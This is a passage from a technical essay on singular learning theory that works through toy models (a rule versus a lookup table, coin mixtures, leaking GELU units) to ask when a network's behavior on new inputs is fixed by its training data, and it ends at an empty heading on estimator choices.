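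The upper bound holds because the loss grows at most quadratically with distance from the zero-loss set, so every setting within a small multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the set has a loss below $\varepsilon$. If the set has codimension $k$, these settings alone have a volume of order $\varepsilon^{k/2}$.

The bounds agree if the loss curves upward in every direction away from the zero-loss set. Graziani proves a version of this for networks whose units compute powers. If the map from parameters to functions has its maximal rank $k$ at every solution, then $\lambda = k/2$ and the multiplicity is 1.

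Otherwise $\lambda$ may lie strictly between the bounds, as at $a = 0$ above, where the rank is 0, the codimension is 1 and $\lambda = 1/4$. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a formula for one class of such cases. Suppose that $r$ of a model's $d$ parameters change the predictions at first order, the others change them only at order $m$, and all these effects are independent. Then

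$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{d - r}{m}\right),$$

so each of the weaker parameters counts as only $1/m$ of an ordinary one.

One of Kurumadani's examples is a model that picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The coins land heads with probabilities $\tfrac12 + \theta_1 - \theta_2$ and $\tfrac12 + \theta_2$, and the data come from a fair coin. Increasing $\theta_1$ makes heads more likely overall, which changes the predictions at first order. Changing $\theta_2$ makes one coin more likely to land heads and the other less likely, so the first-order effects cancel. The loss is $\theta_1^2 + 8\theta_2^4$ to leading order, so $\lambda = 3/4$. This is equivalent to one and a half parameters, although the model has two and both must take the right value.

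### A rule and a lookup table

The next model can solve its task with a general rule or by memorizing each answer. Let the training inputs be $N$ different nonzero numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all equally likely, with $N$ at least 3. The correct answer to each input is the input itself, plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The model's output is

$$f(x_i) = a x_i + g\, t_i,$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_N$ is a lookup table with one adjustable entry per training input, and $g$ is a gate that controls how much the table contributes. The table has no entry for a new input $x'$, so there the output is $f(x') = a x'$. The model has $N + 2$ parameters, and its loss is

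$$K = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( (a - 1)\, x_i + g\, t_i \big)^2.$$

In the rule solution, the gate is zero, so the model fits the training data only if $a = 1$, and the table can contain anything. If $x$ is the vector of training inputs and $t$ is the vector of table entries, the errors on those inputs form the vector $(a-1)x + g\,t$. When $x$ and $t$ are not parallel, this vector is short only if $a - 1$ and $g$ are both small, and each must be within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero. Small changes to the table don't alter this condition near the solution, so the volume is of order $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda = 1$.

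The rule solution also has $\lambda = 1$ if the table is a multiple of $x$, for example if it is all zeros, but the Hessian no longer shows this. At such a point, changing $g$ has the same first-order effect as changing $a$, or none, so the Hessian has rank 1 and gives a lower bound of only 1/2. But most nearby tables are not multiples of $x$, and for those $g$ must stay near zero. The codimension is 2, so $\lambda$ equals the upper bound of 1.

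With the gate at any other value, $a$ can also take any value, but then each table entry must make up the difference:

$$t_i = \frac{(1 - a)\, x_i}{g}.$$

Given $a$ and $g$, every entry must be within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of this value. The rank and the codimension are both $N$, so $\lambda = N/2$. The table below lists some solutions.

| $a$ | Gate $g$ | Table entries $t_i$ | Answer to $x'$ | $\lambda$ |
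|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | anything | $x'$ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_i$ | 0 | $N/2$ |
| 1/2 | 1 | $x_i/2$ | $x'/2$ | $N/2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $x'$ | $N/2$ |

All the solutions give the same training answers. The solution in the last row also answers the new input correctly, since its table contributes only zeros. It still has $\lambda = N/2$, because with the gate open any change to an entry causes an error on a training input. So $\lambda$ here depends on the implementation, not on the answer to $x'$. A wrong answer to $x'$ does imply $\lambda = N/2$ in this model, but only because the rule solution must use the same $a$ for training and new inputs.

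For $N = 10$, the coefficients are 1 and 5. After $n = 1{,}000$ examples, the difference of 4 contributes $4 \log 1{,}000$, or about 27.6 nats, to the difference in free energy (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). That corresponds to a factor of $10^{12}$ in posterior weight.

The rule solution's true advantage is smaller at this sample size, because the free energy formula leaves out terms that don't grow with $n$. Each table entry affects only one of the ten inputs, which occurs about 100 times in 1,000 examples. The ten entries therefore add about $5 \log 100 = 23.0$ nats to the free energy, rather than $5 \log 1{,}000 = 34.5$. The rule solution adds $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$ nats, since $a$ and $g$ affect every input. The gap is about 16 nats, or a factor of ten million, before including constants that depend on the prior.

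*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) finds a similar contrast in an economic model where two sets of parameters explain the data equally well. The posterior concentrates on the set with $\lambda = 1/2$, which requires only one coincidence, while the other set requires two separate coincidences.

### What the gate costs

The rule solution doesn't use the lookup table, but the table still affects its coefficient. Without a table, the model would be $f(x) = ax$, with $\lambda = 1/2$. The other 1/2 comes from the gate, which must stay at zero to keep the table's contents out of the answers. A parameter that must stay at zero adds as much to the coefficient as one that must stay at any other value, so counting only the parameters that visibly contribute to the output would miss the gate.

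How much the gate adds to $\lambda$ depends on its form. If the table's contribution were $g^2 t_i$ instead of $g\,t_i$, small values of $g$ would raise the loss less, and the gate would typically add only 1/4. With a ReLU gate, $\max(0, g)\, t_i$, any negative $g$ makes the table's contribution zero. The gate then adds nothing to $\lambda$, like the silent units of the previous section, and the rule solution has $\lambda = 1/2$. The table solutions still have $\lambda = N/2$ in both variants.

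A path of zero-loss solutions connects the table to the rule. Along it, every table entry is $t_i = x_i$ and the gate is $g = 1 - a$. As $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the training answers stay correct and the answer to the new input rises from 0 to $x'$. The coefficient stays at $N/2$ until the gate closes at $a = 1$, where it drops to 1. By contrast, the two Turing machines that differed on the string BA had the same coefficient along the whole line between them.

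With a finite sample there is no such sudden drop. For $N = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the data confine each table entry to a range of about $0.1/|g|$. At $g = 0.05$ that range is about 2, so if the prior already keeps the entries between $-1$ and 1, the data barely constrain them further. A table solution with a nearly closed gate then has almost the same free energy as the rule.

For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring $\lambda$ at a chosen loss scale $\varepsilon$ instead of taking the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$. They define an effective parameter count as twice this $\lambda$, computed using the average squared difference from the network's own outputs on the training inputs in place of the loss. In their example, the loss is $c^2 w^2 + w^4$ with a small constant $c$. The coefficient is about 1/4 at losses well above $c^4$, where the $w^4$ term dominates, and about 1/2 at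 losses well below $c^4$, where the $c^2 w^2$ term dominates.

### Different routes, one constraint

Suppose now that two features of the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in training, and that the correct answer is their common value. The model is

$$f(x) = a x_1 + b c\, x_2.$$

The model can use $x_1$ through the single weight $a$, or $x_2$ through the two weights $b$ and $c$ in series. The training loss is proportional to $(a + bc - 1)^2$, so it is zero exactly when $a + bc = 1$. For any $b$ and $c$, keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ confines $a$ to an interval around $1 - bc$ with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ at every solution.

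The solution $a = 1$, $b = c = 0$ uses only $x_1$, whereas $a = 0$, $b = c = 1$ uses only $x_2$. On the new input $(1, 0)$, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The first route has one weight and the second has two, but both solutions have the same $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ does not favor either one in this model. The training loss depends on these weights only through the total $a + bc$, so a change in one weight can offset a small error in another. Replacing $bc$ with a product of 20 weights would not change $\lambda$ either.

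Other terms in the free energy may still favor one of them. Suppose each weight has an independent standard normal prior. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the surface $a + bc = 1$, with a density proportional to the prior density divided by $\sqrt{1 + b^2 + c^2}$. This density is about 2.9 times as high at the solution that uses $x_1$ as at the solution that uses $x_2$. The posterior therefore slightly favors the shorter route, but more examples do not strengthen this preference.

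The rule and the table had different coefficients because the zero-loss set of that model has pieces of codimension 2 and $N$. In the model with two features, every solution lies on one surface of codimension 1, and the loss curves upward away from it everywhere. If the rank equals the codimension at two solutions, their coefficients can differ only if their codimensions differ.

Graziani describes a less obvious case of equal coefficients, in a network with polynomial activations. Three families of parameter settings compute the same function, and no symmetry of the architecture, such as rescaling the weights into and out of a unit, turns a member of one family into a member of another. After discounting these symmetries, the model has eight parameters. All eight affect the function at first order in each family, and $\lambda = 4$ throughout. Near any of these solutions, a change of coordinates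 turns the map from parameters to functions into a projection onto eight coordinates, so no quantity that depends only on the loss near one solution can distinguish the three implementations.

Coinciding features also matter in larger networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trace some of a network's degeneracy to linear dependence among the activations (unit outputs) in a layer. Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations on the training inputs span only 60 dimensions. The incoming weights of each unit in the next layer can then change in 40 directions without affecting that unit's output on those inputs. If the next layer has 50 units, there are 2,000 free directions, which lowers the upper bound on $\lambda$ by 1,000. Another network with the same outputs but activations spanning 90 dimensions would have only 500 such directions. Two implementations can thus differ in how many free directions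 they have, even if both use every weight.

$2\lambda$ is therefore only loosely the number of parameters a solution uses. Twenty weights in series may count as one parameter, a closed gate still counts, and the parameter that moves two coins apart counts as half.

### Error correction

Murfet and Troiani argue that two programs which compute the same function can have different geometry, so the posterior can favor one of them. They give error correction as a possible cause. If one of their noisy Turing machines must read an entry correctly every time, a misreading probability of $w$ makes the probability of a wrong answer proportional to $w$. The loss is then of order $w^2$, so the entry adds 1/2 to the local learning coefficient, as an ordinary constraint does.

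If the machine still gives the right answer after any single misreading, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to $w^2$ and the loss to $w^4$, so the entry adds only 1/4 to $\lambda$. Murfet makes this argument for a single symbol of a program in the post *Simple versus Short*, and concludes that simplicity, in the sense of a low $\lambda$, includes robustness to errors.

For several entries, Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. Let $d$ be the number of different errors that may occur, and suppose the machine gives the right answer on every training input after any combination of up to $C$ of them. Then

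$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C + 1)}.$$

This again follows from a volume calculation. A wrong answer requires at least $C + 1$ errors, so if every error probability is below $\delta$, the loss is at most of order $\delta^{2(C+1)}$. The loss is therefore below $\varepsilon$ if $\delta$ is a small multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/(2(C+1))}$. The settings that meet this condition already have a volume of order $\varepsilon^{d/(2(C+1))}$.

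The bound applies to a restricted model in which only selected entries may be wrong. If every entry could be wrong, the machine might write the wrong state at the last step, with no later step to correct it. Murfet and Troiani state that their bound does not apply to the coefficient in the full parameter space.

The example is the machine from the previous section that accepts strings containing an A. Six errors can change a training answer on their own. Excluding them leaves 24 allowed errors, each harmless on its own. The general bound for 24 error directions is 12 with $C = 0$ and 6 with $C = 1$.

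The restricted coefficient is much lower than either number. With those six errors excluded, the machine can give a wrong answer only if it goes from accept to reject after reading a blank or a B. The loss stays small if these two error probabilities are below about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is at most 1. The coefficient is low mostly because the machine doesn't need the entries in question, not because it repairs errors.

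Murfet and Troiani compare one entry in two machines that accept the same strings, the second of which was found by an earlier computer search. The entry gives the state that the machine enters after reading an A in the reject state. If only this entry may err, $\lambda = 1/2$ for both machines. Murfet and Troiani do not calculate full coefficients for two machines with the same function.

Redundancy can lower the coefficient in some designs and raise it in others. *Simple versus Short* suggests running a program several times and taking a majority vote. Suppose a program has 100 entries with independent effects on the answer, so that $\lambda = 50$. If it runs three times, a wrong answer requires errors in at least two runs, and each of the 100 entries contributes 1/4 to the coefficient instead of 1/2. If the code that counts the votes adds 20 entries that contribute at most 1/2 each, the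 total is at most $25 + 10 = 35$, so the 120-entry program has a lower coefficient than the 100-entry one.

This works because all three runs read the same entries, with fresh errors each time. Storing three separate copies of an entry and taking the majority has the opposite effect. If the copies err with probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the chance of a wrong majority is approximately

$$w_1 w_2 + w_1 w_3 + w_2 w_3.$$

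The settings that keep this below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ have a volume of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. The three copies together therefore contribute 3/4 to the local learning coefficient, more than the 1/2 from a single copy, even if the vote has no errors.

An ordinary neural network has no fresh errors of this kind, because each weight keeps the same value throughout a calculation. In online comments, Murfet nevertheless suggests that self-repair may lower a network's free energy, because it makes behavior robust to small changes in the weights, which means a low $\lambda$. Murfet calls this an intuition and notes that nobody had tested it. In transformers, for example, researchers have found backup heads, which take over when another component fails. But self-repair would have to correct small errors to lower $\lambda$, which depends only on arbitrarily small changes in the weights. A backup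 that responds only when a whole component is missing would not change the loss near the solution, so it would not change $\lambda$.

### Description length

People often explain simplicity as description length, the number of bits in something's shortest description. The local learning coefficient is related to description length mainly through the precision of the parameters. After $n$ examples, the data determine an ordinary parameter to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Writing it down to that precision takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ nats, which is what one constraint adds to the free energy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) generalizes this to singular models such as neural networks by proving that there is a two-part code, which describes the model and then the data, whose excess length for large $n$ involves the local learning coefficient.

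Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect $\lambda$ to the length of computer programs. The Solomonoff distribution gives each string of data a probability $M$ by adding up all the programs whose output begins with that string, with a program of $\ell$ bits weighted by $2^{-\ell}$. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that draws parameters from a model's prior, at a resolution that increases with the number of examples, and then generates data from them. It reproduces the probability that a Bayesian learner with this model would assign to the data, to within a factor of about 5.2. For data $X^n$ from a suitable model that can fit the truth exactly, it follows that

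$$-\log M(X^n) \le n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m - 1) \log\log n + \text{a bounded term},$$

where $w_0$ is an optimal parameter setting, and $\lambda$ and $m$ belong to the model as a whole. The length of the program that describes the model is part of the bounded term, whereas $\lambda$ multiplies $\log n$. A longer program for the model would therefore raise the constant without necessarily raising $\lambda$.

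Murfet cites an earlier theorem that, for noisy Turing machines, the learning coefficient is in a certain sense a lower bound on the length of the shortest program. Murfet likewise regards the local coefficient of a neural network only as a lower bound on the length of its program. For a single solution, even this bound holds only if the length counts every parameter separately. In the rule-and-table model with a million training inputs, the solution with $a = 1$, an open gate and a table of zeros can be described in a few words, but its local coefficient is 500,000. The pattern in the table shortens the description but doesn't reduce the number of entries that the training loss constrains.

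## When behavior on new inputs is a by-product

The corner-seeking mouse walks past cheese in the middle of the maze because its route leads that way. If every small change to the weights that alters this behavior also disrupts the mouse's moves in the training mazes, the training loss already constrains the behavior. The behavior is then a by-product of computation that the training inputs require. One way to check is to add the new inputs to the training distribution, labeled with the network's own outputs, and see whether the learning coefficient rises.

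### The joint coefficient

Take a solution $w^*$ with zero loss and choose some new inputs. Let $D(w)$ be the average, over these inputs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers at $w^*$ and the answers at $w$. It is zero at $w^*$, whether or not those answers are the ones the designers wanted. The joint coefficient $\lambda_J$ is the local learning coefficient at $w^*$ of the joint loss

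$$J(w) = K(w) + D(w).$$

Giving $K$ and $D$ different positive weights would not change $\lambda_J$, since it would change $J$ by at most a constant factor.

The joint coefficient is at least $\lambda$. Since $D$ is never negative, every setting with $J < \varepsilon$ also has $K < \varepsilon$, so the volume for $J$ is at most the volume for $K$ and can't shrink more slowly. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove for analytic losses in general that if one loss is nowhere larger than another, its coefficient isn't larger either. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) uses the same fact for sums of squares, where adding another square never lowers the coefficient.

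We call the difference $\lambda_J - \lambda$ the extra complexity of the off-distribution behavior. Neither "joint coefficient" nor "extra complexity" is a standard term in singular learning theory. The closest published concept is the behavioral loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, which also compares a network with its own outputs, but only on training inputs.

The extra cost has no effect on how much posterior weight the region around $w^*$ gets, which depends on $K$ alone. It describes how that weight is spread over different answers to the new inputs. Among the nearby settings with $K < \varepsilon$, the share that also has $J < \varepsilon$ is, apart from constants and logarithms,

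$$\frac{V_J(\varepsilon)}{V_K(\varepsilon)} \approx \varepsilon^{\lambda_J - \lambda}.$$

With an extra cost of 1/2 and $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$, this share is about 1%.

In the linear model $a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_2 = 0$ in training, the joint loss constrains $b$ as well as $a$. This raises the local learning coefficient from 1/2 to 1, and the increase is the same for every value of $b$. Suppose $x_2$ records whether there is cheese in the middle of the maze. A network with $b = 0$ ignores such cheese, but training does not keep $b$ at zero, so ignoring the cheese adds the same 1/2 to the coefficient as any other response.

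Ignoring something is therefore not always a by-product, but it can be if the same weight also matters in training. Let $x_3$ record whether there is cheese in the corner, so that $x_3 = 1$ in every training maze, and let the model be $a x_1 + b(x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_1$ varies. Training now determines both $a$ and $b$, so $\lambda = 1$, and requiring the model to ignore $x_2$ does not increase it. A network that applies the same cheese detector at every position is closer to this model than to the first one.

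### The rule and the table with one new input

In the rule-and-table model, the output is $a x_i + g\,t_i$ on the $N$ training inputs and $a x'$ on a new input $x'$. At a rule solution, $a = 1$ and the gate $g$ is zero. If the table isn't a multiple of the training inputs, a training loss below $\varepsilon$ already keeps $a$ within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of 1. The new input adds the term

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2 x'^2,$$

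which is at most a constant times $K$ near the solution. If $D \le CK$, then $K \le J \le (1 + C)K$, so the two losses have the same coefficient. The joint coefficient is therefore 1, the extra cost is zero, and the answer to $x'$ is a by-product.

The condition $D \le CK$ makes the idea of a by-product precise. It implies that the new inputs add nothing to the local learning coefficient, and that the new answers can't change unless the training loss rises. Lin's ideals give an algebraic way to check the condition. If the error at the new input belongs to the ideal generated by the training errors, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most a constant times the sum of the squared training errors.

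At a table solution the gate is open, and the training loss leaves $a$ and $g$ free. The new input adds a squared term in $a$. In suitable coordinates the joint loss is a sum of $N + 1$ independent squares, so the coefficient rises from $N/2$ to $N/2 + 1/2$. This is a case of a general rule in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) that the coefficients of parts that share no parameters add.

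The local learning coefficient increases by the same 1/2 for the table solution that happens to answer $x'$ correctly, which has $a = 1$, an open gate and a table of zeros. Training does nothing to keep that answer correct. A thousand new inputs would also add only 1/2, because the answers to all of them depend on the single parameter $a$.

### A zero extra cost is a sign, not a proof

The extra cost in the rule and the table isn't a reliable test of whether training fixes the new behavior. Two small models show that training can fail to fix it when the extra cost is zero and can fix it when the extra cost is nonzero. In both models, $x_2 = 0$ in training, the correct answer is always 0, and the new input is $(0, 1)$.

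| Solution | $\lambda$ | Joint coefficient | Extra cost | Can the new answer change at zero training loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, with a table that isn't a multiple of the inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Table | $N/2$ | $N/2 + 1/2$ | 1/2 | yes |
| $uv\,x_1 + v\,x_2$, at $u = v = 0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes |
| $u^2 x_1 + u\,x_2$, at $u = 0$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | no |

Up to constant factors, the model $uv\,x_1 + v\,x_2$ has training loss $K = u^2v^2$. This loss is zero on two crossing lines, as in Levine's example, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and multiplicity 2. The output at the new input is $v$, so the joint loss is $u^2v^2 + v^2$, which behaves like $v^2$ and also has $\lambda = 1/2$. But on the line $u = 0$, changing $v$ changes the output at the new input without raising the training loss.

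The coefficient does not reflect this because the share of nearly optimal settings that keep the new answer falls only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If $u$ and $v$ lie between $-1$ and 1, the share is about 11% at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 6% at $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. Only the multiplicity changes, dropping from 2 to 1.

Even the multiplicity may stay the same. The rule solution with table entries $t_i = x_i$ is the end of the zero-loss path with $g = 1 - a$, along which the answer to $x'$ changes. At this point, the coefficient and the multiplicity are both 1, with or without the new input. The path doesn't affect either number because most nearby tables aren't multiples of the inputs.

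The model $u^2 x_1 + u\,x_2$ fails the test in the other direction. Its training loss $u^4$ is zero only at $u = 0$, so training determines the answer to the new input. But the coefficient doubles, because the joint loss behaves like $u^2$ near $u = 0$. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, two losses can have the same zero set and different coefficients, because their low-loss volumes shrink at different rates.

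The increase here reflects how slowly training determines the answer at the new input $(0, 1)$. A training loss below $\varepsilon$ keeps $u$ within about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of zero, but an equally small loss at the new input requires $u$ to be within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. After $10^8$ examples, $u$ is typically about 0.01. The error at the training input $(1, 0)$ is about 0.0001, and the error at $(0, 1)$ is a hundred times larger.

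### Bushnaq's bound for inputs from any source

The joint coefficient requires a list of new inputs and describes only the limit of small losses. Bushnaq's September 2025 bound, in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, holds for any number of examples and any sequence of inputs, even if the inputs come from the training distribution at first and from elsewhere later.

In this setting, the labels are 0 or 1, and a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of parameter settings. It predicts each label in turn and updates on the correct one. Its error is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the labels surprise it. Choose any reference network $w^*$ in the box and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $W_\epsilon$ be the set of parameter settings whose log-probabilities, to base 2, differ from the reference network's by at most $\epsilon$, for both labels and on every possible input.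 Define

$$C = \log_2 \frac{\text{volume of the box}}{\text{volume of } W_\epsilon}.$$

This is the number of bits needed to specify the reference network to precision $\epsilon$. The bound for $n$ inputs is

$$\text{learner's total error} \;\le\; \text{reference network's total error} + n\epsilon + C.$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Multiply the probabilities that the learner gives to the correct labels, one after another. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the whole prior, of the probability that each network gives to the full sequence of labels.
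2. Leave out all networks outside $W_\epsilon$. Probabilities are never negative, so this can only lower the average.
3. Each remaining network gives every correct label at least $2^{-\epsilon}$ times the reference network's probability, so it gives the full sequence at least $2^{-n\epsilon}$ times the reference network's probability.
4. These networks make up a fraction $2^{-C}$ of the prior. The learner's probability for the sequence is therefore at least $2^{-C} \cdot 2^{-n\epsilon}$ times the reference network's. Taking minus the logarithm, and averaging over the possible labels, gives the bound.

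Suppose $C$ is 1,000 bits at $\epsilon = 0.001$. Over 100,000 inputs, the learner's total error exceeds the reference network's by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per input. But the bound applies only to the total, so if the last 10,000 inputs are of a new kind, nearly all of the excess may fall on the first few of them. The bound also assumes that the learner keeps updating on the correct labels, so it gives little assurance about a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

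A smaller $\epsilon$ makes $n\epsilon$ smaller but $C$ larger, and one can choose the value that gives the best bound. Goodfire's post also notes that one may leave out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. This puts fewer conditions on $W_\epsilon$, which can lower $C$.

$C$ resembles $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, but membership in $W_\epsilon$ depends on the worst case over all inputs, not on an average over training inputs. If the reference network has $K = 0$, a network that matches it on every training input but not on one new input also has $K = 0$, yet isn't in $W_\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$. As with the joint coefficient, networks are compared with the reference network's answers, whether or not those answers are right.

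Using the worst-case error instead of the average can change the coefficient even if there are no new inputs. In the earlier model with output $\max(0, w^2 - x)$ and uniform $x$, the average squared error gives a coefficient of 1/6. The largest squared error, at $x = 0$, is $w^4$, which would give 1/4.

Bushnaq leaves open whether $C$ grows like $\lambda' \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, for some $\lambda'$ analogous to the learning coefficient, and whether the sampling methods used to estimate $\lambda$ could also estimate $C$. In its post, Goodfire expects $C$ to be at least $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, because a solution that generalizes to all inputs also generalizes to the training distribution. How much larger it is in practice is an open question. Levine lists a predictive theory of behavior outside the training distribution as an open problem.

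Comparisons of $\lambda'$ with $\lambda$ must allow for their different units. A small parameter change typically alters log-probabilities in proportion to its size, but raises the loss in proportion to the square of its size. With $d$ ordinary parameters, $\lambda'$ would therefore be $d$ and $\lambda$ would be $d/2$, even if every input came from the training distribution. For the same reason, the best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a bound of about $d \log_2 n$ bits of excess error for large $n$, twice the $\tfrac{d}{2} \log_2 n$ from Watanabe's theory.

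### Smooth networks

So far, new behavior could vary freely because some parameters had no effect on the training inputs. This may be impossible in a smooth network. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Networks built from tanh units, for example, are analytic functions of their inputs. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) states the identity theorem: two analytic functions that agree on a nonempty open part of a connected open domain agree on the whole domain.

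If the support of the training distribution contains an open region, such as a small interval when the input is a single number, then any two analytic networks with zero loss agree on that region and therefore on every other input in the domain. For tanh networks, the exact outputs also determine the network itself under certain conditions. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes how Fefferman recovered the network from the points in the complex plane where its output has singularities.

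The extra cost is then also zero for any finite set of new inputs, provided the outputs are also analytic in the parameters. The training errors generate an ideal. Up to any fixed order in the parameters, the error at an input $x$ belongs to this ideal exactly when each of a finite list of analytic functions is zero at $x$. These functions are zero throughout the open region, so by the identity theorem they are zero at new inputs too. An error that belongs to the ideal up to every order belongs to the ideal itself, so $D \le CK$. Therefore, in the exact limit, all behavior on new inputs is a by-product.

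The conditions are hard to meet. ReLU networks aren't analytic. The linear model is, but its training inputs lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, which contains no open region of the plane, so $b$ remains free. Text consists of discrete symbols, and a simulated maze has finitely many layouts, so those inputs don't fill an open region either.

Even where the theorem applies, it requires exact agreement. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, considers functions of a complex variable whose values in one region are known only approximately. However accurate the approximation, it implies "no bounds whatsoever" on the values elsewhere, because for any point outside the region and any chosen value, some polynomial takes that value at that point and is tiny throughout the region.

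If the function can't exceed a known size, the extrapolation error can be bounded, but accuracy may still fall quickly with distance. Trefethen considers a function on a long strip of width 2, with values known at one end. Getting three correct digits at a distance of $2\pi$ from that end requires 45,000 digits there. Averaging over $n$ noisy examples gives an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 45,000 digits would take about $10^{90{,}000}$ examples. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) finds that, for sample errors of a given size, sampling beyond a certain density doesn't reduce the extrapolation error. A network with a fixed number of parameters is less flexible than an arbitrary analytic function, but it can have the same problem.

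### Leaking units

A smooth unit can have an output very close to zero. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z = -5$, the output is about $-1.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

Suppose a unit has an output of size $\delta$ on the training inputs and 1 on some new input, and that it contributes to the network's output through a weight $c$. If the correct answers require $c = 0$ and the noise has variance one, then

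$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 c^2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 = \frac{K}{\delta^2}.$$

Adding $D$ to $K$ does not change the learning coefficient, since $D$ is a constant multiple of $K$. But for $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the constant is $10^{12}$. A network with $c = 1$ has a training loss of only $5 \times 10^{-13}$, although its output on the new input is wrong by 1.

After $n$ examples, the data favor $c = 0$ over $c = 1$ by $n\delta^2/2$ nats on average. The two networks start to become distinguishable when $n\delta^2$ is about 1, which takes $10^{12}$ examples. If the prior already keeps $c$ within about 1 of zero, the weight adds about 0.0005 nats to the free energy at a billion examples, about as much as a weight that affects only inputs of probability $\delta^2$. Plain gradient descent is no faster. The derivative of $K$ with respect to $c$ is $\delta^2 c$, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it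 takes about $10^{13}$ steps to reduce $c$ substantially.

The leak does make it possible to rule out extreme behavior with fewer examples. With $c = 1{,}000$, the error on the training inputs is 0.001, and a million examples are enough to start to distinguish this network from one with $c = 0$. On a real computer, though, rounding removes a small enough leak entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $10^{-8}$ to an output of 1 gives exactly 1.

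Smoothness thus moves the unit's contribution from the increase caused by new inputs into $\lambda$ itself, but only in the limit of small loss. In the earlier example $a x + c \max(0,\, g x + h)$, the silent unit left $\lambda$ at 1/2, and one new input on which the unit is active raises it to 1. If we replace the ReLU with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$, and the correct answers are those of a network with nonzero $c$ and $g$, all four parameters affect the training answers in different ways. Then $\lambda = 2$ with or without the new input, however small the leak is. But at a loss scale far above the square of the leak, the smooth unit's parameters can vary as freely as a silent unit's, and the measured coefficient is still about 1/2.

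## Measured coefficients of networks that fit the same data in different ways

The volume $V(\varepsilon)$ is too hard to calculate for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by making small random changes to the trained parameters and recording how much the loss rises. They have done this for networks that fit their data in different ways, such as by memorizing answers or learning a rule. What researchers can learn about new inputs from an estimate depends on whether the loss covers only the training examples or the whole distribution those examples came from.

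### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the average loss of networks near a solution $w^*$. Suppose we sample parameter settings near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tK(w)}$, where $K(w)$ is the loss and $t$ is large. If the volume of settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the sampled losses have a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda - 1} e^{-t\varepsilon}$. Their mean is $\lambda / t$, so multiplying the average loss by $t$ gives $\lambda$. For $K = w^2$, the average loss is $1/(2t)$, which gives the correct value of 1/2.

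Lau and colleagues set $t = n\beta$ with $\beta = 1/\log n$, and use the loss $L_n$ on the $n$ training examples. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*) \right).$$

With this $\beta$, the average of $nL_n(w)$ exceeds $nL_n(w^*)$ by about $\lambda \log n$, which is the complexity term of the free energy. For $n = 10{,}000$, $n\beta$ is about 1,086, so if $\lambda = 5$, the average loss of the sampled networks is about 0.0046 higher than the trained network's loss.

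The samples come from a random walk that starts at $w^*$. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the parameters slightly toward $w^*$. The pull comes from an extra term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2$ in the exponent. Without this term, the walk could drift along directions that don't change the loss and end up near a solution with a different coefficient.

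Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The exact coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a smaller test with two matrices, 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ units in between. The exact coefficient is $100r - 0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, so the linear term was about 13% too small and the quadratic term about 14% too small.

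### Choices that change the estimate

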